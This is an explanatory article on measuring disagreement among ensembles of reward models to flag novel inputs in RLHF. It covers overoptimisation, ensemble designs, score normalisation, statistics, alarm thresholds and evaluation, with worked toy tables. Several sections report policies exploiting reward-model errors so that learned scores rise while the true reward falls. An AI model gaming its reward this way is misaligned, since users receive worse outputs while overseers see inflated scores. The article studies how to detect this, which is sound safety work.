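# Disagreement among reward models as a measure of novelty

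## What a reward model is and why disagreement might reveal novelty

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a language model's response or to an agent's behaviour. Developers can't pay people to rate every output of a training run, so they fit a reward model to a limited set of human judgements and use its scores for the rest. This works reasonably well when the outputs resemble the ones that people judged. When they don't, the score may be badly wrong, and the score alone doesn't show this. Disagreement among reward models is one proposed warning sign. A developer trains several reward models for the same task (an ensemble, with each model a member), gives them all the same input and measures the spread of their scores. A wide spread is supposed to indicate novelty, meaning that the input differs in some respect from the reward models' training data.

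### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons, which people often find easier to give than scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to train it. With language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt. The reward model is then usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

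The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952. For a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a reward function $r$,

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only differences between scores. This doesn't matter for a single reward model, but it makes scores from several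 models harder to compare.

### Why optimisation produces novel inputs

Developers use the trained reward model in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they draw $n$ responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they change the weights of the language model or agent (the policy) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is still the dominant way to align language models with what users want, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026).

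KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting one, averaged over responses from the new policy. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its start. The usual formula for best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is strictly an upper bound. It gives about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for choosing the best of 16 responses. The largest run in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) chose among 12,500 responses and reached about 8.4 nats.

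Both procedures look for responses with exceptionally high scores, and a response can score that high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The comparisons used to train the reward model stay fixed while the policy's outputs change. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) treats it as inevitable that a policy in training will generate responses outside the reward model's training distribution. The mismatch can exist before optimisation begins. In the dialogue task of Eisenstein and colleagues, people compared responses written by a 52-billion-parameter model, but the policy was a different, smaller model.

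Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model of 6 billion parameters played the part of the human. Its scores counted as the true or "gold" reward, and it labelled 100,000 comparisons for training and validating smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against the small models. The small models' scores went on rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. This is overoptimisation: optimising a learned reward until its score still rises while the true reward falls. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

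$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. Under the best-of-n formula the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the gain has gone.

If a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would still raise the true reward, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that the downturn in their experiment came either from noise with a different distribution or from something besides noise. Perhaps reward models make larger errors on responses far from their training data, and tend to score those responses too high. A measure of novelty would help in that case, but would help less if the trouble is mostly heavy-tailed noise on familiar responses.

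Those models were small by present standards. The newest follow-up, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), finds a tighter link to training data. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. Its theory predicts that the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. In the experiments, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variance in the best gold reward reached when labels were clean, and about 95% when they were noisy. At the smallest model size, $\log M$ fitted about as well. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons support at most another 2.3 nats of KL divergence, or roughly a tenfold increase in $n$.

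In the theory, every response has its own independent reward, so the comparisons provide no information about a response that appears in none of them, and the best estimate of its reward is the average. This is an extreme case, because real reward models generalise from one response to another, but it clearly illustrates what happens when data runs out.

Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula above also fits methods that tune a policy directly on preference data, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

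A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but detecting novelty requires a number for each input. KL divergence is an average over a whole distribution, so it does not identify the responses with unreliable scores. Gao and colleagues also note that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and raise KL only a little.

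### Many functions fit the same comparisons

Disagreement could supply that number because a finite data set never determines a function completely. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper's simplest example is a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. In neural networks, changing the random seed can be enough to produce a different solution, and solutions that perform equally well on held-out data may behave very differently in deployment.

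A toy reward model has the same structure. Suppose it scores an answer as $r = a c + b w$, where $c$ is the number of correct claims and $w$ is the length in hundreds of words. Suppose also that every answer in the training data contains one correct claim per hundred words. The comparisons can then determine the sum $a + b$, say 1, but not the individual values of $a$ and $b$. Model A ends training with $a = 1, b = 0$ and rewards correctness, while model B ends with $a = 0, b = 1$ and rewards length.

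| Answer | Correct claims | Length (hundreds of words) | Score from A | Score from B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| New, padded | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| New, very long and accurate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

No held-out test from the same source could separate A from B, since they predict the same preference for every such pair. They disagree on the padded answer. The gap between their scores is always $|c - w|$, so it measures how far an answer departs from $c = w$, the one regularity that held throughout the training data. Distance from the training answers does not by itself affect the gap. The last answer in the table is far longer than anything in the data, yet the models agree about it, and they are right if people wanted correctness. If both models had turned out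 like B, both would have given the padded answer a 6, and the gap would not have revealed their shared error.

Training nearly guarantees that the reward models in an ensemble agree where the data constrain them. They may disagree elsewhere if training happened to lead them to different solutions.

Real reward models behave somewhat like A and B. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, at three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. On one summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two of the models with separately pretrained base models each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, their picks differed more than half the time. The correlation between the models' rankings fell during reinforcement learning, and it fell most when the KL penalty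 was weak. This matches the prediction, but the result is about whole policies, so it doesn't show whether disagreement identifies the individual responses with wrong scores.

Reward models can disagree even before optimisation begins. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten identically trained reward models disagreed about the same benchmark responses, and attributes this to limited data and the randomness of training. Interpreting disagreement as a sign of novelty therefore requires knowing how much disagreement is normal.

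### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain about a comparison for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty with examples. Uncertainty about whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, because it comes from randomness and further study of the coin will not remove it. Uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic, because although someone who knows no Swahili might also put it at 50-50, a dictionary would give the answer.

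Some of a reward model's uncertainty comes from disagreement among human annotators, which more data would not resolve. Coste and colleagues put the usual rate of agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and much of the remaining disagreement may be difference of taste. Uncertainty due to novelty is different, because training on more comparisons of the right sort would remove it.

An ensemble offers a way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each of four members gives the first response in a pair a 50% chance of winning. For another pair, two members give the first response a 95% chance and two give it 5%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but in the first case the members agree that the responses are evenly matched, while in the second they have learned different things. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) therefore uses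 the average prediction to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

The boundary is less firm than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one is allowed to add, since a new feature can separate two classes that had overlapped. Labelling each judgement with its annotator might likewise let a reward model learn some of what looked like noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about which function of a given type is best and doubt about whether that type of function is adequate at all. An ensemble whose members all share one architecture can express the first kind of doubt but has no obvious way to express the second.

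### Three places to measure novelty

Disagreement measures how much the members' scores for a single input differ from each other. It is computed in output space, the space of predicted rewards, and the training data affect it only through what the members learned.

A detector can instead work in input space, comparing a new input directly with the training inputs without using any reward model. It can compare texts, observations or general-purpose embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's content). In the toy example, this detector would flag the very long, accurate answer as unusual even though A and B score it identically.

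A reward model turns its input into hidden states, which are vectors of internal activations, and computes its score from them. A detector that uses these hidden states needs only one reward model. It compares the vector for the new input with the vectors for the training data and checks whether the new one is an outlier. Similarity then depends on the features that this reward model has learned, so the detector may miss a difference that those features don't capture.

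### Where the idea came from

Disagreement among models was first used to choose which examples to label. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained a committee of learners, each drawn at random from all those consistent with the data so far, and asked for a label only where half the committee answered yes and half no. In a game where the learner seeks a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, a large committee splits evenly near the middle of the remaining interval. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, compared with a slower power law for random questions. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell applied the idea to deep neural networks. They trained five networks by default on the same data, with different random starting weights and data order, and obtained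 higher uncertainty on inputs unlike the training set. On a toy regression problem, they also found that the variance of several networks' point predictions was a worse measure of uncertainty than the variance obtained from networks trained to predict it. Reward-model ensembles mostly rely on the variance of point predictions. Christiano and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 for reward predictors learned from human preferences. They trained each member on its own random resample of the comparisons and sent people the pairs on which the members' predictions varied most, with mixed results. Ensembles remain the predominant method for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, according to the survey of methods in *RewardUQ* (2026).

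## Training the ensemble and computing its disagreement

Two training runs with the same starting weights, data and random seed give essentially the same reward model, so anyone building an ensemble has to make its members differ. Most builders start every member from the same pretrained language model and let the members diverge during fine-tuning. This is called a finetune ensemble. Pretraining each member separately gives more variety but takes far more compute.

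### Separate copies of the model

The most direct method is to fine-tune several complete copies of a pretrained model. Gleave and Irving did this in 2022 with models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member started with the same pretrained weights and a new, randomly initialized final layer, and training updated every layer. They also used bootstrapping, in which each comparison received a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, chosen separately for each member and fixed across passes through the data. The average weight is still 1, but each member learns from only about half of the comparisons, and any two members share about a quarter of the full set.

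In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five members of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters without bootstrapping, because a member that trains on less data has a higher validation loss. Every member trained on the complete set of 46,000 prompts, so the members differed only in the random initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. Gleave and Irving's results give little reason to accept lower accuracy in exchange for bootstrapping. It brought their ensemble's disagreement slightly closer to its actual errors on average, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

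The toy reward model from earlier, $r = ac + bw$, makes it easier to see what each source of difference can contribute. Its score splits into two parts:

$$r = \frac{a+b}{2}(c+w) + \frac{a-b}{2}(c-w).$$

Every training answer had $c = w$, so the second part was always zero. Each training step therefore changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so $a - b$ keeps its random starting value. Once the members have learned the same $a + b$, their scores for a new answer spread in proportion to $|c - w|$, and the spread is larger if their starting values differed more. Bootstrapping doesn't help here, because $c = w$ holds in every subset of the data. It can help with patterns that appear in only some of the comparisons, since each member then learns from a different selection.

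Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, would pull $a - b$ towards zero in every member, so the members would end up agreeing about the padded answer without any evidence. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets weight decay to zero and, for its ensembles, uses a penalty that pulls each member towards its own random starting values, which preserves variety. A finetune ensemble has little random variety to preserve, because only the final layer's weights start out different in each member. A final layer that reads a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has about 4,000 weights, in a model that may have 7 billion.

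An ensemble of full copies of the reward model needs a lot of memory. With $k$ members, it has $k(M+L)$ parameters, where $M$ is the size of the pretrained network and $L$ that of the final layer (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*). Three members of 7 billion parameters need about 42 gigabytes for their weights alone, at two bytes per parameter. Zhang and colleagues could use such an ensemble for best-of-n but not with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models), which would have required loading all the members during training.

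### Adapters, heads and dropout

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. It adds the product of a $d \times r$ matrix and an $r \times d$ matrix to a $d \times d$ weight matrix, where $r$ is small. *RewardUQ* builds ensembles of eight such adapters with $r = 16$. For $d = 4{,}096$, each adapter trains about 131,000 numbers per weight matrix instead of 16.8 million. Each member has its own adapter and final layer but shares the pretrained weights with the others. This saves memory but little time at scoring, because each adapter changes the hidden states throughout the network, so every member still needs its own pass.

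Zhang and colleagues found that training LoRA adapters alone worked poorly because the underlying network had not learned to predict rewards. They therefore first trained the whole network and several final layers on one set of preferences, then froze the network and trained a separate adapter and final layer for each member on another set. The members share whatever the network learned in the first stage, including its mistakes. With three members on a 7-billion-parameter model, the LoRA ensemble matched three full copies in best-of-n and gave the best results in PPO. Those experiments used the mean of the members' scores, so they don't show whether the spread of the scores is a good way to detect novelty.

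Sharing one encoder (the network up to its last hidden state) among several final layers, called heads, reduces computation further. This design needs only $M + kL$ parameters and one pass per input. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), a 1.3-billion-parameter model with three linear heads reached about the same gold reward under PPO as three separate models did. It trained for one pass through the data, while each separate model trained for three. The policy's reward was the minimum of the three scores, which drops when any one head gives a low score, so the result is indirect evidence that the heads differ usefully. Gleave and Irving's results don't bear directly on this design because they fine-tuned every layer of each member separately, although Ahmed and colleagues describe the Gleave and Irving ensemble as a shared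 backbone with separate heads.

Linear heads have a geometric limit. If $z$ is the shared hidden state and $h_i$ the weights of head $i$, then apart from a constant

$$r_i - r_j = (h_i - h_j) \cdot z.$$

With three heads, the differences between them span at most two of the thousands of directions in which $z$ can vary. A new response can move $z$ far in any of the other directions without changing the disagreement. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads on top of a frozen encoder, each a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. This lets more directions affect the disagreement, although any two inputs with the same hidden state still get the same disagreement.

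A frozen encoder also needs to have the right features already. In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, with base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, heads did much better on encoders already tuned as reward models with about 26 million preference pairs than on general-purpose ones. LoRA ensembles and dropout depended less on the choice of encoder. No method was best in every setting.

Dropout needs only one trained model. It sets a random selection of activations to zero during training, and a developer can leave it on afterwards to score the same input several times with different random masks. *RewardUQ* uses 20 masks just before the last layer of a policy tuned directly on preference data. The reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the tuned policy and its probability under the original model. The ensemble members share all their trained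 weights, and because the masks come so late, most of the computation happens only once per input.

It is less clear that the resulting spread measures novelty. Take the simple case of a final layer that computes the reward as $\sum_j w_j z_j$. Dropout at rate $p$, with the usual rescaling, gives a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 z_j^2.$$

The spread of scores under dropout depends on the dropout rate and on how large each contribution to the score is. The frequency of similar inputs in the training data affects the spread only through the weights. So a familiar response with large activations can have a wider spread than an unfamiliar one with small activations.

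| Method | What differs between members | What they share | Parameters for $k$ members | Full passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies, bootstrapped | Data weights and initial final layer, then all weights | Pretrained starting weights | $k(M+L)$ | $k$ |
| Full copies, all data | Data order and initial final layer, then all weights | Pretrained starting weights, all comparisons | $k(M+L)$ | $k$ |
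| LoRA adapters | Adapter (size $A$) and final layer | All the large weight matrices | $M+kL+kA$ | $k$ |
| Separate heads | Head only | Encoder and hidden state | $M+kL$ | 1 |
| Dropout before the last layer | Random mask only | All trained weights | $M+L$ | 1 |

### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, also begins with several fine-tuned reward models but then averages their weights into one. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, summarise the finding as follows: merged models may beat ensembles of predictions on both robustness and efficiency. The merged model cannot supply a disagreement, though. Write $\theta_k$ for the weights of member $k$ and $\bar\theta$ for their average. If the members are close together,

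$$r_{\theta_k}(x,y) \approx r_{\bar\theta}(x,y) + (\theta_k - \bar\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta r_{\bar\theta}(x,y).$$

The last term averages to zero over the members, so the merged model's score is close to their mean score. But that term also made the members' scores differ, so merging removes their disagreement and leaves only one score per response. A developer who wants both the merged score and the disagreement can keep the original members and run the extra passes.

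Merging doesn't always improve the score either. Lou and colleagues merged pairs of 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Merging improved the models they had trained by regression but worsened those trained to fit a whole distribution of scores.

### Making the members' scores comparable

Suppose five members give one response the scores in the second column below. The standard deviation is 2.09, which looks like serious disagreement. The third column has the same members' scores for a reference response to the same prompt.

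| Member | Response | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −2.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.09 | 2.12 | 0.09 |

After subtraction the standard deviation is 0.09. All five members rate the response about one point above the reference, and nearly all of the original spread came from the constant, written $C(x)$ below, that the Bradley-Terry model leaves free for each prompt $x$. Each member had settled on its own. (These figures divide the squared deviations by 5, following the variance formula of Coste and colleagues. *RewardUQ* divides by one less than the number of members, which would give 2.34 and 0.10. Either is fine if the threshold uses the same formula.)

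The same constant can also distort measures that look more careful. *RewardUQ* puts an interval of two standard deviations on each side of a response's mean score and calls a comparison confident if the two intervals don't overlap. With the raw scores above, the intervals would run from about −2.8 to 6.6 for the response and from −3.8 to 5.6 for the reference. These intervals overlap, so the comparison would not count as confident, even though every member scores the same one higher by nearly the same margin.

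Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the constant during training. For a pair with scores $r^+$ for the preferred response and $r^-$ for the other, they add a small penalty on the sum, so that the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \eta\,(r^+ + r^-)^2.$$

Shifting both scores by the same amount changes only the second term, which is smallest when the two scores are equal and opposite. Member 1's scores of 2.1 and 1.1 would become 0.5 and −0.5. If all five members' scores were centred exactly like this, the standard deviation for the response would be 0.045, half the value in the table, because each score would be plus or minus half the margin. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. However, its search over settings selected a weight of zero for the head ensembles on three of the ten base models.

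The penalty applies only to the training pairs, so the members' constants may diverge again on an unfamiliar prompt. The raw spread would then mix disagreement about the prompt's constant with disagreement about the response. That divergence may be a sign of a novel prompt, but it doesn't show which responses to the prompt have unreliable scores.

Subtracting a reference score, as in the table, works on any prompt and with members that are already trained. It removes $C(x)$ exactly but requires scoring one more response per prompt. The reference could be an answer from the starting policy or one that a person wrote. Its familiarity to the members matters more than its quality, because if they disagree about the reference, every response to that prompt will look novel. Averaging over several references reduces this risk. In best-of-n, the candidates can serve as the references, since each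 member's mean score over the $n$ candidates contains the same constant. A candidate that closely resembles the reference will get a low disagreement regardless of its quality, because the subtraction also cancels the effect of any unusual features they share.

Standardising usually means subtracting each member's mean score over a large data set and dividing by that member's standard deviation. This removes a constant that is the same for all prompts, but not a constant $C(x)$ that varies from prompt to prompt. Standardising separately within each prompt removes $C(x)$, but it also erases the size of the differences between scores. With two responses per prompt, every member's scores become +1 and −1, whatever the original margin. Dividing by a member's standard deviation also discards information about confidence, because under the Bradley-Terry model a margin of 4 is a more confident prediction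 than a margin of 1.

Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as judgements of toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free constant to correct for, because the labels fix the scale.

### Choosing a statistic

Once the scores are comparable, several methods can combine them into one number. The table applies three of these methods to four invented ensembles of five members each, using scores that are margins over a reference response.

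| Members' margins | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest gap | Variance of preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.064 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.000006 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 1.60 | 4 | 0.011 |

The simplest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the rewards that the ensemble's members give an input. Coste and colleagues use the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation and so ranks inputs in the same order. It would also flag the same inputs if the threshold were squared.

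Gleave and Irving take the variance of the members' probabilities that one response beats the other. The free constant cancels out of these probabilities, and their variance stays between 0 and 0.25. The trouble is in the third row. The members' margins are as far apart as in the second row, but the variance of the probabilities is about ten thousand times smaller, and even lower than for the ensemble in the first row, whose members nearly agree. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is almost flat at large margins, so 5 and 9 both become probabilities above 99%. For small spreads around a probability $p$,

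$$\text{variance of probabilities} \approx p^2(1-p)^2 \times \text{variance of margins}.$$

Whether this is a defect depends on the use. Gleave and Irving wanted to choose comparisons for people to label, and there's little point in labelling a pair when every member confidently predicts the same answer. But a detector used during optimisation has to work on pairs with large margins, because the responses that optimisation finds, including any overrated ones, tend to score far above ordinary responses. A statistic that shrinks as the margin grows could miss an overrated response.

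Lou and colleagues use the largest gap between any two members. It's easy to interpret, but it can't distinguish an evenly spread ensemble (second row) from one with a single outlier (fourth row). The gap also grows with the number of members. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is about 1.7 standard deviations for three members, 2.3 for five and 3.7 for twenty, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble size won't suit another.

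Rank correlation compares only the order in which ensemble members rank responses, so the free constant and differences in scale don't affect it. To follow agreement during reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 training steps and computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of members' rankings. Because the correlation describes a set of responses, it can't identify a single suspicious one, and it suits monitoring a whole policy better than screening individual outputs. It is also coarse. With five responses, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, whether their scores were nearly tied or far apart, and members whose margins differ tenfold have a correlation of 1 if their orderings match.

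Each of these numbers is an estimate from a small sample of the reward models that the training procedure could produce. If those models' scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation from three members will fall between 0.16 and 1.92 times its true value 95% of the time. With twenty members, the range is 0.68 to 1.31. Three members therefore give a very noisy measurement for ranking inputs by their spread. This favours using many members that each take little compute over a few that take more, if the smaller-compute members differ enough from one another. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that three heads may be about right for limiting overoptimisation, but they were judging the minimum of the heads' scores rather than their spread.

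### Separating label noise from disagreement

The members above each give a single score. Lou and colleagues trained reward models of 8 billion parameters that give a mean and a variance, in the manner that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended for neural networks in general. They call such a model an uncertainty-aware reward model (URM). Its training data, HelpSteer 2, has ratings of each response on attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute, the URM outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a normal distribution, and training makes the recorded ratings $R$ as probable as possible. Up to a constant, this minimises

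$$\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \log s.$$

A larger $s$ reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term, so the best $s^2$ is the typical squared error. If raters give very different scores to similar responses, $s$ will be large for those responses.

In an ensemble of URMs, the total variance of a rating is the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means. Suppose three members predict means of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, each with a standard deviation of 1.2. The average predicted variance is 1.44 and the variance of the means is 0.007, so the members agree about a response on which raters differ. If they instead predict means of 1, 3 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average predicted variance is 0.09 and the variance of the means is 2.67. Almost all of the uncertainty then comes from disagreement among the members, and only this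 second case should trigger a novelty alarm.

The choice of loss strongly affects the variance a URM learns to predict. Lou and colleagues also trained URMs by drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating. The expected penalty is $(R-\mu)^2 + s^2$, which is always lower for a smaller $s$, and the predicted variance shrank to almost nothing. These URMs were more accurate on RewardBench than the other version trained from the same base model (92.9% against 91.7%), so a developer who selects on accuracy alone would pick the version whose variance is useless as a measure of label noise.

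Even with the right loss, the separation is imperfect, because outside the training data nothing ties $s$ to actual disagreement among raters. Lou and colleagues compared responses from HelpSteer 2 with answers to multiplication problems using random numbers, which served as unfamiliar inputs. The gaps between three URMs were larger on the multiplication problems, as they had hoped, but so were the predicted variances. Multiplication has right answers, so little of the extra variance can reflect differences in taste, and the predicted variance rose partly because the inputs were unfamiliar. The test was also easy, since the familiar examples came from the training set itself, and the appendix lists only three examples of each kind.

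*RewardUQ* takes a different view of models trained on comparisons. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the reward is a fixed number and all the randomness lies in the choice between two responses. Label noise then shows up as a predicted probability near 50%, and any spread in the rewards is epistemic. Adding normally distributed noise to the rewards flattens the sigmoid and pushes predictions towards 50%, so the choices on a single pair can't show whether the difference in reward is small or is larger but noisier. Ratings of individual responses, such as those in HelpSteer 2, make it possible to estimate the noise directly.

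### Setting an alarm threshold

A standard deviation of 0.8 can't be interpreted without knowing what is normal for the ensemble. Lou and colleagues tried several fixed thresholds in PPO and kept the one that gave the best policy, which requires a full training run for each threshold. For another training method, they kept the half of the pairs with lower uncertainty. That rule discards half the data even if all of it is familiar.

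A quantile of the ensemble's disagreement on held-out familiar data gives a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. The developer sets aside $n$ inputs from the same source as the training data, computes the disagreement on each and sorts the results. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the value in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ from the bottom, rounded up. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 1%, this is the 991st value. The disagreement on a new familiar input is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions among the sorted values, and 10 of those lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%. This method doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution. A 1% target requires at least 99 inputs, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest value.

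That 1% is an average over possible held-out sets. For any one set of 1,000, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and more data would narrow that range.

The held-out inputs must be ones that no member trained on. Members tend to agree more on comparisons they trained on, so a threshold set from training data would be too low and cause too many alarms. The held-out inputs should also go through the same steps as later inputs, with the same references and the same number of members. Retraining the ensemble requires recomputing the threshold.

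The threshold also depends on which data counts as "familiar". When the training comparisons come from a different model than the policy, as in the dialogue task of Eisenstein and colleagues, a threshold based on them might flag many of the policy's ordinary responses before optimisation begins. A threshold based on the starting policy's responses would treat those as normal, so its flags would reflect only what optimisation changed. An overall false alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of prompt. If a tenth of the held-out data is code and all the false alarms fall there, an overall rate of 1% means a rate of 10% for code. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of prompt fixes this if there's enough data for each.

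Optimisation increases the number of chances for a false alarm. If 1% of familiar responses exceed the threshold, the probability that at least one of 16 familiar candidates in best-of-n does so is about 15%, assuming their disagreements are independent. Among 12,500 familiar candidates, the largest number that Coste and colleagues used, the expected number of false alarms is 125. Checking only the winning response avoids these extra chances, but the winner has an unusually high score, and if high scores and high disagreement tend to occur together, its false-alarm rate will exceed 1%. The threshold can be corrected by running the same selection on held-out prompts, with responses that one is willing to call familiar, and using the 99th percentile of the winners' disagreement.

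The quantile is computed only from familiar data, so it doesn't determine how many novel responses the alarm will catch. Suppose that one response in a thousand is novel and has a badly wrong score, and that the alarm catches half of these. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. If the ensemble members share the error, the alarm may catch none of these responses.

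## Testing whether disagreement predicts reward errors

To find out how many bad scores a disagreement alarm will catch, a developer needs inputs whose true reward is known or can be estimated much more accurately than the ensemble can estimate it. The developer computes the ensemble's error and disagreement on each input, then checks whether errors are larger where disagreement is higher.

### Comparing disagreement with known errors

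Human labels are the most direct way to measure reward errors, but each label is a noisy yes or no. If 60% of people prefer the first of two responses and the ensemble predicts exactly 60%, a single label will favor the second response 40% of the time, even though the prediction is correct. Collecting several labels per comparison reduces this noise but multiplies the cost. A stronger reward model, like the gold model of Gao and colleagues, can replace the human labels. The ensemble's error can then be measured on every input, but the measured error is zero wherever both make the same mistake.

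This example uses eight invented responses, each scored as a margin over a reference response. The error is the ensemble's mean margin minus the gold model's margin, once both are on the same scale. A positive error means the ensemble overrates the response.

| Response | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | +1.5 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| E | 0.5 | +0.4 |
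| F | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| G | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| H | 1.1 | −2.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the responses by disagreement with their order by size of error, ignoring the sign. If $d$ is the difference between a response's two ranks and $n$ the number of responses, it equals

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $\sum d^2$ is 22 and the correlation is 0.74. Response C contributes 16 of the 22 because it ranks third by disagreement and seventh by error.

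AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad response has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen fine one. Calculating it requires a cut-off for bad errors. If we count errors of more than one point in either direction as bad, C, G and H are bad and the other five responses are fine. G and H each have higher disagreement than all five fine responses, while C has higher disagreement than only A and B. The bad response therefore has higher disagreement in 12 of the 15 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5.

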